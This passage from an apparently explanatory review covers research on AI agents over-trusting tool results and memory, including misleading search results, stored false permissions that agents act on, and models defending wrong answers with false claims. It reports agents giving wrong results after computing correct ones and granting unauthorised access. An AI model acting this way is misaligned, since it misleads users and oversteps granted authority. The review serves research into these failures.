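| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Arithmetic word problems with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

The first two rows give F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of the answer match those of the correct one. In every case, the agent did worse with misleading results than with none. On the Wikipedia questions, the gap is larger for GPT-4o, which had more knowledge of its own but lost nearly all the benefit of it.

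These scores measure how much misleading search results harmed a model's performance, which isn't quite the same as how much the model believed them. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps when the results were misleading, so it may often have run out of steps while searching instead of accepting a false answer. That would still be giving the tool too much weight, since the model could have answered from memory.

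Repeated misleading results hurt models much more than a single one. When Qwen2.5-7B got one misleading search result and accurate ones afterwards, it scored 39.1, not far below the 44.8 it reached with accurate results throughout. When every result came from a related but wrong page, it scored 9.5. GPT-4o also coped fairly well with a single false result at the start, and its performance collapsed only when the false results continued. Agents can evidently recover if later results are accurate, but they are poor at abandoning a source that keeps returning bad ones.

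Those experiments used errors that the researchers introduced on purpose. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that real tools make, using an agent that answers questions about images with tools for tasks such as reading text and detecting objects. They asked the agent for its best answer just before and just after each of 15,782 tool calls. The result changed a wrong answer to a right one in 11.8% of calls and a right answer to a wrong one in 9.9%. The other 78.3% didn't change whether the answer was right.

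In a smaller sample, a model judged whether each tool's output matched the image. When the output was wrong and the agent's answer had been right, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This is well below most of Yang and colleagues' override rates, but the comparison is loose because the errors occurred naturally, the probe measured only the immediate effect of one call, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the sample.

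A plainer contradiction had a much bigger effect. Liu and colleagues showed the agent an image containing some object, along with a false report that a detector hadn't found it. The agent's probability that the object was visible fell from 0.993 with a report consistent with the image to 0.142 with the false one. A prompt telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised it only to 0.461.

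Because warnings came too late to undo the damage, Liu and colleagues built a small classifier that reads the text of the agent's work so far and the proposed tool call, then blocks calls that seem unlikely to help. Calls per question fell from 2.73 to 1.02, while average accuracy stayed roughly the same. This saves money and keeps some bad results out of the context. But the classifier runs before the tool returns a result, so it can't distinguish a true result from a false one.

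### The case for deferring to tools

One objection to calling all this overreliance is that agents are given tools so they can use the answers, and these agents had no way of knowing that researchers had replaced the results.

The numbers strongly support the objection. Six of the models in Yang and colleagues' study answered 94.2% of the questions correctly with accurate search results, but only about 53% from memory. If search is about as reliable as the first figure suggests, the formula gives a probability of 0.94 that the search result is right when it disagrees with the model's memory. The argument is even stronger for code execution. Even a model that solves 94% of arithmetic problems should defer to an executor that is right 99.9% of the time, because the executor would be right in about 98% of their disagreements.

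A high adoption rate therefore doesn't prove bad judgment. The override rate is more informative because it counts the cases in which deferring replaced a correct answer with a false one. But researchers identify those cases with an answer key, which the agent doesn't have, so the override rate is a better measure of the harm from deferring than of whether deferring was reasonable.

*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) gives an example of deference that looks worse than it is. An agent had to assign each research paper to one of 40 subjects. Its tool was a graph neural network, a model that makes predictions from the connections between items, in this case citations. The agent's answers matched the network's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, and the paper calls the agent a "parrot".

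Copying the network's answer was still sensible. Without tools, the same language model chose the right subject for 16% to 42% of papers, depending on how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation graph shared its subject. The network was right for 30% to 71%. At the upper figures, the formula gives the network a 77% chance of being right when the two disagree. With 40 subjects, both can easily be wrong, but the network's answer is still more likely to be right.

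Wang and Vemuri argue that the agent gave up better alternatives. A selector that was given the right answers, and so always chose the best available one for each paper, would have beaten the agent by 12 to 22 percentage points. Selectors built from information available at the time recovered at most about a third of that gain. One alternative was to look up the subjects of neighbouring papers, which gave 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for the network. However, the lookup tool belonged to a separate agent, and the agent with the network could not call it.

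A more convincing criticism is that the agent did little to check whether the network was wrong. The network came with a second function that returned an anomaly score. According to the prompt, a higher score meant the network was more likely to be wrong. The agent could make six calls per paper but made only one in 83% of cases.

The same criticism applies to Yang and colleagues' agents, and here the objection fails. A code executor's general reliability justifies trusting it until its output looks wrong, but it doesn't justify accepting a result with the wrong sign, as GPT-5.4 nano did in 43.8% of such runs, or reporting a wrong number after working out the correct one. The tool's answer may still be the best one, but the agent should tell the user that it got a different one.

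### Whether stronger models defer less

Wang and Vemuri claim in their subtitle that stronger models defer more. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and agreement with the network rose from 60% to 97% to 98%. Almost all of the increase came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. An even smaller model barely managed to call the tool.

This probably shows small models learning to use a tool properly. The smallest model that could call the network often departed from its answer, and lost accuracy by doing so. Two models from other developers, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the network only 53% and 60% of the time. Their disagreement also made them less accurate, as they were right on 32% and 36% of papers, while the network was right on 49%.

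Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models generally adopted fewer false results, with exceptions such as GPT-OSS-120B, which adopted slightly more false calculations than GPT-OSS-20B. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering also helped. For the 30-billion-parameter version, reasoning cut the override rate for search from 75.2% to 38.5%, but the rate for sub-agents rose slightly, from 21.5% to 24.0%.

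They also gave 90 of the search questions to four larger commercial models.

| Model | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The override rates are below the main test's 56.4% average, but the samples are small and the researchers used one attempt without the tool instead of three. The plausible range for Claude Sonnet 5 is 13.6% to 54.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which isn't in this group, had the lowest override rate for search in the main test, at 21.3%.

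The studies are compatible if greater capability first raises deference, by making a very weak model competent enough to use a tool's answer, then lowers it, as better knowledge and reasoning give the model more grounds for rejecting a bad answer. The evidence for the second effect is reasonable but uneven, and models still defer a lot despite it. Under the formula, a model should also defer less as its own accuracy rises, so a strong model that deferred as often as a weak one would be making a bigger mistake.

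### Prompts, labels and warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent that its tools may be wrong. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt. Compare told the model to check the tool's result against what it already knew, Verify told it to look for independent evidence when the two conflicted, and Disclose told it to report any conflict to the user.

| Instruction | Adoption, search | Adoption, sub-agent | Adoption, code |
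|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Compare reduced adoption most for search and sub-agents, but it also made models doubt accurate results. Average accuracy with true search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Verify did not have this effect, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a starting point.

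The instruction to verify may work better in practice than it did in this test. Every search returned the false answer, and repeated calls to the sub-agent returned the same false summary, so an agent that followed the instruction had little independent evidence to find. In a real pipeline, a second search would often return the correct answer.

Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something better to use instead. Zhang and colleagues had software repeat each search and discard results that didn't match. When 70% of results were false, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 50 points on questions it could answer without evidence and lowered it by 5.4 points on the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer few questions without search, the method did more harm than good. Prompts urging scepticism improved both models' F1 scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points.

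Another option is to label results with their source. Yang and colleagues marked false search results as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X, and told the models to consider the source. Adoption barely varied with the label, at 72.4% for Wikipedia, 72.2% for Reuters, 72.0% for Reddit and 71.1% for X. Earlier findings on named sources are mixed. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) reviews one study that found models accept misleading endorsements more readily from experts, and another that found claims of expertise make little difference.

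Stating the reliability outright worked only slightly better. The six models adopted 71.5% of results labelled 0.10 and 73.7% of those labelled 0.95. They were right about half the time on their own, so the formula's answer is close to the label. If they had taken the labels at face value, they should have rejected most results labelled 0.10 and adopted nearly all of those labelled 0.95. The labels "Low" and "High" had a somewhat larger effect, with adoption at 70.3% and 74.9%. When the prompt didn't mention the labels, none of them had a statistically significant effect on average.

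Guo and colleagues measured more precisely how models respond to a source's stated reliability. They gave small models multiple-choice questions followed by a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", and sampled hundreds of answers to each. They recorded the change in each answer's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of all other answers. In two of the models, a hint attributed to the user's dog raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average. An increase of 2 raises a probability of 25% to about 71%.

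They then told those two models how accurate the source was. Suppose the source picks the right option with probability *r* and otherwise chooses at random among the three wrong ones, each with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The log-odds should then change by

log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

This follows from the same reasoning as the formula for disagreements. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so the change should be zero, and a source that does worse than guessing should make its suggestion less likely. As stated accuracy increases from 5% to 95%, the correct change rises by 5.89, but the observed change rose by 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B.

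Both models also moved towards the suggested answer when the source's stated accuracy was zero. If a source is always wrong and suggests X, the answer is not X. The models did move away from X when a professor told them directly that the answer was not X, so they could use negative evidence stated in words but failed to infer it from the accuracy figure.

Explicit warnings reduced the effect of hints but did not remove it. Guo and colleagues placed hints in a passage that looked like a retrieved web page and added a warning not to trust it. The log-odds of the hinted answer still rose, but by 1 to 2 less than without the warning. Even a hint attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by about 0.44, enough to increase an answer's probability from 25% to 34%.

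The models in this study have only two to four billion parameters, and the hints were part of a prompt, so the exact figures may not apply to larger agents with real tools. But the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested also responded weakly to reliability labels. A developer who marks a stored note "unchecked" shouldn't assume that the next agent will discount it enough.

### Training and steering

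Training could have created the habit. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial task with two sources of hints, one informative and one uninformative, and then rewarded it for following hints from either. The model learned to follow both, although the informative source still influenced it more. Ordinary training on tool use may have a similar effect if it rewards agents for using results that happen to be correct. The researchers could not check this explanation in the language models they had tested because they lacked the necessary training details.

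Yang and colleagues tested whether several standard training methods could reduce deference in three models. Showing the models examples of successful resistance lowered adoption of false results from 83.1% to 78.6% in Qwen3-30B but raised it from 68.8% to 78.6% in GPT-OSS-20B. Direct preference optimization, with resistance to a false result as the better answer in each pair, lowered adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers lowered adoption in one model and raised it in the other two.

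The training sets were small, with 258 examples of successful work and 327 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers with far more data might do better, but the experiments suggest that training on a few hundred examples of scepticism won't fix the problem and can reduce accuracy when the tool is right.

The models' internal activity nevertheless contained information that could have helped identify false results. Yang and colleagues recorded this activity in three models just after a code executor returned a number, using only runs in which the model went on to accept it. From these recordings, a simple classifier distinguished true numbers from false ones with a score of at least 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

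The researchers then tried to use this difference for steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. The pattern was the average difference between activity after false results and after true ones. At low strength, steering lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on those problems from 23% to 29%. At the same strength, Gemma 4 31B's adoption fell only from 28% to 25%, and its accuracy fell from 17% to 7%, so the pattern didn't simply reduce trust and increase independent calculation. At higher strength, steering lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results to 3%, but it also cut the model's accuracy with true results from 100% to 10%.

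## When a model's own text comes back as a tool result or a memory

An agent can create a false tool result without tampering by writing down a guess and reading it back later, as in the enterprise plan case.

### How a stored inference loses its origin

The loss often begins with the wording of the note, because memory software tends to turn conversations into short factual statements, and words like "probably" are easy to cut. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a tentative remark about a colleague called Alice being promoted to admin. Both stored it as a plain fact about her access rights in every trial, while a control store that kept each message word for word never did.

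Compressing a note can also remove an explicit warning. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) audited 250 notes that five models had compressed from text containing an unverified claim. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the notes no longer indicated that the claim was unverified.

Programming mistakes add to the problem. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a report on deploying an agent's memory, describes a merging step that rebuilt each combined entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped the rest, including the count of earlier experiences that supported the entry. A second bug counted an experience twice whenever the model repeated that experience's number during a merge, which overstated the entry's support. The developers now run a test that compares the total support before and after each merge.

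A note that was true when an agent wrote it can also be false by the time another agent reads it. Kwon gave both products conversations in which Alice started as an admin and later lost that status. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their memory, and an agent using it granted her no unauthorised access. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the old fact without any sign that it might be out of date, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of her requests with one product and 75% with the other.

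A model's note that has lost its hedge, its warning and its link to the original conversation can look like the result of a database lookup when it is retrieved.

### Why retrieval adds no evidence

Suppose the support thread makes it 70% likely that the customer is on the enterprise plan, and the first agent saves a note that they are. The memory store will return this note to anyone who searches for the customer, whether or not it is true, because the search compares words and never looks at the customer's account. Once the note exists, retrieving it changes the odds as follows:

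new odds = old odds × P(note returned | enterprise) / P(note returned | not enterprise)

The two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1. The odds stay at 0.7 to 0.3, and the claim is still 70% likely.

If the agent mistakes the note for a billing lookup that is right 95% of the time, it will use a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95 to 0.05) instead of 1. This raises the odds from 2.3 to about 44, and the probability from about 70% to 98%, even though the note only repeats the agent's earlier guess.

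An agent that never saw the thread learns from the note that an earlier agent read something and drew this conclusion. That is evidence no stronger than the thread itself. If the note quotes the thread, the later agent can judge the evidence for itself and perhaps correct the first agent's reading, but the quotation adds no evidence beyond what the thread contains.

### Three studies of Claude Opus 5

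Bronder tested whether the form in which a claim arrives affects how readily a model repeats it. Each conversation referred to an item by a meaningless label and asked Claude Opus 5 for the item's colour code. The model could answer AMBER, ORCHID, SABLE or ABSTAIN. Bronder planted a code in the conversation and left out the correct one, so the model could not check whether the planted code was right.

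In the first two studies, the user's opening message told the model to retrieve a particular record. A prewritten tool call, its result and an assistant statement followed, in that order. In one version, the tool result gave a code for the item in question. In another, the assistant's statement gave the code, and the tool result was about a different item. The table shows how often the model repeated a wrong code.

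| Study (2026) | No claim | Assistant's statement | Tool result | Tool result marked "unchecked" | Announced plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 9 August | 0/24 | 0/22 | 14/24 | 15/24 | not tested |
| Second, 13 August | not tested | 0/24 | 7/24 | not tested | not tested |
| Third, 14 August | not tested | not tested | 57/60 | not tested | 60/60 |

The first study was exploratory. Two of its trials with the assistant's statement had no valid answer because the model made an unexpected tool call, but counting both against the hypothesis would still leave a gap of 12 in 24. For the second study, Bronder set a criterion for success in advance, and the results met it. If the two versions were equivalent, a gap as large as 7 to 0 in that direction would occur about once in 200 attempts (*p* = 0.0047).

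The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the rate for tool results halved in four days. Bronder could not tell whether this was chance or a change in Anthropic's service. The rate also varied with the planted word. In the first study's trials with an ordinary tool result, the model repeated SABLE in 8 of 8, ORCHID in 4 of 8 and AMBER in 2 of 8, although the evidence for all three was the same.

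On their own, these two studies suggest that models treat tool results as more authoritative than ordinary text. The third study compared the two more fairly. In the opening message, Bronder told the model that there would be two records, one from a tool and one in plain text, and that it should inspect both. Both records then appeared in the final user message with the same fields. Bronder varied only which record concerned the item in question.

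The model repeated the wrong code in all 60 trials when the claim was in plain text, and in 57 of 60 when it was in a tool result, abstaining in the other three. If the tool channel had authority of its own, the model should have repeated the claim less often in plain text. So a claim didn't need to come from a tool to be fully effective, and the earlier gap probably had another cause.

The most likely cause is that the earlier comparison was lopsided. The user had asked for the record that the tool returned, but the assistant's statement was unrequested and unsupported, and the model gave it no weight. When the user asked for the plain text too, the difference disappeared.

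The third study doesn't prove that the two channels are equal. Plain text reached 100%, so the tool result could not have scored higher even if it had a real advantage. The instruction to inspect both records may also have been strong enough to hide any difference between the channels. Bronder therefore claims only that the tool format was unnecessary in this task.

Memory is still a concern because an agent that searches its memory store gets back a record it asked for, and Opus 5 tended to follow records in that situation. But the model may not be any more careful if the same note arrives as plain text.

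Several limitations make it unwise to generalise further. One person, Bronder, ran the studies on one model with one artificial task, and wrote the supposed history directly into each request instead of using a memory store. AI systems, including Opus 5 itself, helped design the work and check the results, and the raw data are not public. The model also had no evidence that the planted code was wrong, so repeating it may have been the sensible way to complete the exercise.

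### Labels, wording and a second source

In the "unchecked" version, Bronder tested whether a warning helps by adding ten fields to the record, including a support status of "unchecked" and a notice that "retrieval is not verification". The model still repeated the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, compared with 14 of 24 without the extra fields.

That comparison probably understates the warning's effect. In another 12 trials per version, the planted code happened to be correct, and the model gave it 11 times with the ordinary record but only 3 times with the marked one. The correct code was never in the conversation, so the model couldn't distinguish these trials from the others, and the warning couldn't have helped it tell right codes from wrong ones. It is therefore fairer to combine all 36 trials per version, in which the model followed the ordinary record 25 times and the marked one 18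 times. The warning may have made the model somewhat more cautious, though chance could produce a gap of that size.

A claim's wording may matter more than a label beside it. Kwon told an access-control agent in several ways that Alice was an admin, when she could only view files. When the claim was stated flatly, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Attributing it to a user barely changed this, except in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the rate fell to 47%. Attributing it to an official "system of record" had no effect. But when the sentence said that Alice was "probably" an admin, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, and when it described her status as recorded but never verified, no model granted more than 1%.

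A separate "unverified" tag on facts from mem0 worked less well, reducing wrongly granted requests from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In another test, the tag had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen 72B, but Kwon's summary that agents ignore such tags is too strong given the reductions in the first test. Hedging inside the sentence isn't fully reliable either, since most models treated "reportedly" like a flat assertion. All of these results come from small sets of scenarios that Kwon wrote by hand.

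Bronder's record stated the claim without hedging ("The assigned code for item … is SABLE") and put a warning in another field. If Kwon's result carries over to that task, expressing doubt in the sentence itself would have reduced the model's trust in the claim more than the separate warning did. A memory store that keeps the original "probably" would then be safer than one that deletes it and adds a label. This protects only against honest mistakes, because an attacker can write a false claim without hedging.

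Stored permissions are especially risky because a mistaken note can seem to give an agent authority that nobody granted. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026), seven models kept a running memory of who had permission to do what in procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks. The models recorded false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests, with no attacker involved. Agents that later read a false permission acted on it in 99.0% of trials. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) proposes a benchmark for a related failure, in which a claim's wording stays the same and only the authority of its source varies.

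Kwon also tried telling agents not to trust the memory. They stopped granting unauthorised requests, but they also referred every request to a person when the memory was correct. After Kwon added a staff directory, the three models tested made the right decision every time.

Bronder had a similar result in a separate run, where the model could call a tool that looked up the correct code and did so in all 144 conversations. It never repeated a wrong code in the 96 trials that contained one, and it answered correctly in the other 48. The prompt also invited the model to check and described abstention differently, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. In both experiments, the second source was free to use and always right. These experiments show that models can use a reliable check when they have one, but many deployed agents have no such source or would have to pay for it.

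### Whether models can recognise their own words

An agent could discount its own old guesses if it recognised them. Psychologists study a similar ability in people, called reality monitoring, which is the ability to distinguish what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a standard test of this ability for six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families.

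In half of the test's trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to think of a second. The model then had to say whether it had been given the second word or had thought of it. Since it had written the second word in both cases, it couldn't answer just by checking whether the word appeared in its own output.

In the first experiment, the question about the source came either in the same message as the word pair or a few turns later. All six models correctly identified 100% of their own words. They were less accurate with the user's words, largely because they sometimes miscopied them. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% of the user's words right when everything was in one message and 100% when the steps were in separate turns. The smallest Gemma model got 47.9% in separate turns.

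In the second experiment, the models went through a block of word pairs before answering any questions about sources. Sessions had either 20 or 40 trials, and in half of the sessions the model learned after each answer whether it was right.

| Condition in the second experiment | Own words identified correctly | User's words identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
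| Average | 47.6% | 66.4% |

Without feedback, the models attributed most of their own words to the user. In an agent, this would be the more dangerous error, because the agent would mistake its own guess for something a person had told it. People tend to make the same error with word pairs.

Feedback seems to have changed how the models guessed more than their ability to tell their own words from the user's. Average accuracy across the two kinds of word was 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it, where chance is 50%. With feedback, the models called words their own more often and were wrong more often about the user's words. Their stated confidence in this experiment was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

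These are fairly small models, and the strongest current ones may do much better. A model might also recognise a paragraph it had written by its style, which single words lack. But the test left the conversation intact, with each message still showing who had sent it. A memory store usually removes that information, so an agent reading an old note has less evidence of who wrote it.

### Memory stores that keep the origin

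A memory store can record each entry's origin so that the model doesn't have to recognise it. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) takes this idea from the psychology of source memory. Its store keeps the original evidence and the claims drawn from it as separate types of entry, and every claim must point to its evidence. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) extends the principle to merged entries, which inherit the pointers of all the entries they combine.

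A pointer leads back to the evidence, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested three models as checkers on 400 memories written by two existing systems and found that the models rejected unsupported memories inconsistently.

Software can also limit how confidently an agent states a claim, depending on where the claim came from. In *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026), each belief is tagged as coming from the model's training, a retrieved document, an inference or the user. The software assigns the tag based on how the belief arrived, without input from the model. An inferred belief always comes with a hedge, even if the model is very confident in it. This rule would have preserved the doubt about the customer's plan. But Cochinescu tested the system on a model with only half a billion parameters, and the benefit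 of tracking origins was smaller than the margin set in advance.

### When a search returns the model's own articles

A model's text can also return through the web, if someone publishes an answer and a search later finds it. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulates this loop. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search has just retrieved.

In each round, the model answered a question ten times from a set of references. It then expanded one or more of those answers into an online article, which became a reference for later rounds. The simulation had three variants:

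- In Replace All, ten new articles replaced the whole set of references after each round.
- In Replace One, one new article replaced one original reference per round.
- In Search, the original references stayed in a pool to which each round added one article, and a search chose the ten most relevant passages for the model to read.

In one example, GPT-5.2 named the best streamers on Twitch. At first, some streamers appeared in all ten of its answers and others in only two. After five rounds of Replace One, every streamer appeared in all of the answers or in none. One who had started in half of them was now in every one, and another who had often appeared was gone.

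Druck and Smith call this collapse. A question that compares named things, such as streamers or restaurants, has collapsed when all ten answers in a round name the same ones. A more general question, such as how to improve one's personal branding, has collapsed when all the sampled pairs of answers are paraphrases of each other. The table gives the share of questions that had collapsed before and after the simulation, using GPT-5.2 Chat.

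| Variant | Rounds | Comparison questions, start | Comparison questions, end | General questions, start | General questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | 20 | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | 30 | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |

Over the rounds, the answers mentioned fewer different things, used fewer different words and listed the same things in an increasingly similar order. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on most questions in Replace One. Nothing similar happened in a control run without the model's own articles, so repeating the question alone did not cause the collapse.

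Keeping the original sources in the pool made collapse less common but didn't prevent it. The search tended to favour the model's articles over the originals, and the model cited its own articles more often than their numbers would predict. The originals also made up a smaller share of the pool each round, because the pool gained an article but no new outside material. Regularly adding new outside sources might help more, but Druck and Smith did not simulate this.

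After Replace One had swapped in just one of the model's articles, 22.8% of the comparison questions had already collapsed, compared with 28.7% when the model's articles had replaced every reference. After that first swap, the model cited its own article 38.9% of the time, AI-written originals 9.4% and human-written originals 7.4%.

This is partly because the article answered the exact question, which few web pages do. Among references that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap was smaller but still large, at 38.2% for its own articles and 13.3% for the originals. The model may favour text that matches its own style or reasoning, which wouldn't require it to recognise the article as its own. The prompt didn't show where the references came from, because Druck and Smith had removed the web addresses and labelled each reference only with a number.

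Collapse is a loss of variety, and the simulations did not measure whether the answers also became less accurate. But different runs of the Twitch question ended with different lists, so chance had decided which streamers stayed on them. A reader who saw ten references agreeing on a list would have no way of knowing that it was partly the result of chance.

It is unclear how much of this happens outside simulations. Druck and Smith ran an AI-text detector on the references that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026. The detector classified 42.7% of them as AI-generated, but Druck and Smith couldn't tell which ones ChatGPT had written. An agent's private memory may resemble the simulation more closely than the web does, because the agent writes most of it.

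### Flawed experience in agent memory

Agents also store whole pieces of past work to use as examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored work is good, but any mistakes in it can spread to new tasks.

One study compared four policies for managing an agent's memory, testing them on three agents, most often using GPT-4o-mini. The first policy kept a small fixed memory, and the second added every finished task. The third added only tasks that a language model had approved. The fourth added only tasks whose results matched the correct answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer.

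| Agent's task | Fixed memory | Add everything | Approved by a model | Checked against the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |
| Predicting a car's path | 40.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% | 50.9% |
| Detecting network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 60.7% | 63.3% |

Adding everything was worse than adding nothing, clearly so for the first two agents. On health records, the agent that stored everything ended with 2,411 examples and did worse than the one that kept its original 100. Adding only memories checked against an answer key helped all three agents, but a deployed agent rarely has an answer key. Having a model approve memories is more practical and worked well for health records, but the driving agent did slightly worse this way than with a fixed memory.

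A further test on the driving agent gives some evidence of amplification. Xiong and colleagues ran a copy that retrieved the same examples, but with the correct paths in place of the agent's own. The copy did better from the start. The gap widened as the work went on when the agent stored everything, or everything a model approved, but closed with strict checking.

The same problem arises when agents store general lessons instead of examples. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a mistaken lesson could persist after it is deleted. The agent follows the lesson in a new task, stores a record of what it did, and may later learn the same mistake from that record. Deleting the original lesson doesn't change the record or anything the agent has since learned from it.

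They tested this concern with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Agents that stored records of what happened succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks on average. Those that stored lessons succeeded in 49.0%, and those that stored both in 49.3%. The best design, which succeeded in 59.9%, stored only records, drew lessons from them when a task needed them, and discarded the lessons afterwards.

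In a more direct comparison, agents wrote lessons in the same way and either kept or discarded them. Discarding them was better in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama 4 Scout on household chores, where the success rate rose from 26.7% to 54.7%.

The paper's title overstates the case against memory. A standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged only about 41% across the same settings, so even stored lessons usually did more good than harm. The evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes is also indirect. Wang and colleagues found that lessons they had flagged as harmful were associated with later flagged lessons, but they based the flags on how well agents did afterwards, so the association doesn't establish that one lesson caused another. Discarding lessons might also help simply because a lesson written for the current task fits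 it better than an old one.

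## How a model's earlier mistakes affect its later output

A mistake in an agent's memory can spread to later tasks. A mistake can also affect the rest of the same task, because a model rereads its earlier output whenever it writes the next step. If an agent has made ten mistakes by the end of a long job, they may be independent, or one may have caused the other nine. A more accurate model would help in the first case, while catching the one early error might be enough in the second.

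### Three ways for errors to build up

Errors can accumulate without affecting each other. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per step, it gets through 10 steps 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find the number of steps *H* at which the success rate falls to *s*:

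*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. If errors only accumulate, longer tasks contain more of them, but the model is no more likely to make an error at the hundredth step than at the first.

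A false premise is an earlier error that later reasoning depends on. If the refund agent wrongly assumes a customer is on the enterprise plan, it may correctly conclude that enterprise customers qualify for a refund and work out the amount. Each later step follows from the one before, but the refund is still wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives similar examples from longer agent tasks, such as a missing filter in a database query or a plan based on a misdiagnosis.

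Self-conditioning, the effect of a model's earlier output on what it writes next, can do harm even when the next step doesn't rely on earlier steps. For example, an agent that has misread three invoices might become more likely to misread a fourth from a different supplier.

| Process | Comparison that identifies it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Measure the error rate at early and late steps | The rate stays the same |
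| False premise | Correct one earlier statement and leave everything else alone | The errors that relied on it disappear |
| Self-conditioning | Give the model histories of equal length with different shares of errors, then score only the new step | The model makes more errors after the worse history |

Late errors can have other causes too. Models become less accurate as their input gets longer, even if everything in it is correct. Errors also cluster around difficult topics, whether or not one error causes the next. Replacing a model's history with a correct one of the same length and on the same topic helps rule out both explanations.

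### Defending a wrong answer

An influential early study looked at false premises. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The correct answer was always yes.
- Whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college. The correct answer was always no.
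- Whether a traveller could get from one city to another, given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities. The correct answer was always no.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working through the question. ChatGPT was wrong on 60.1% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83.4%. They then defended the wrong answers with false claims. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 was not prime because it equalled 13 × 745, which is 9,685.

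Zhang and colleagues then started a new conversation and asked the same model about the false claim alone, for instance whether 9,677 is divisible by 13. The table shows how often the models recognised their own mistakes.

| Model | Prime numbers | Senators | Flights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36.9% | 68.6% | 96.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 94.3% | 87.0% |

(The paper's counts for ChatGPT on the senator questions, 98 out of 153, come to 64% instead of 68.6%, which would lower its average to about 66%.)

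The new conversation removed the wrong answer from the context. This suggests that the models often had the knowledge to avoid the false claim but made it anyway to support their earlier answer. The evidence is weaker for prime numbers, because "no" was always the right answer when the model checked a proposed factor. GPT-4 had wrongly answered "no" to 374 of the 500 original questions about primes, so a general tendency to answer "no" could explain part of its 92.5%.

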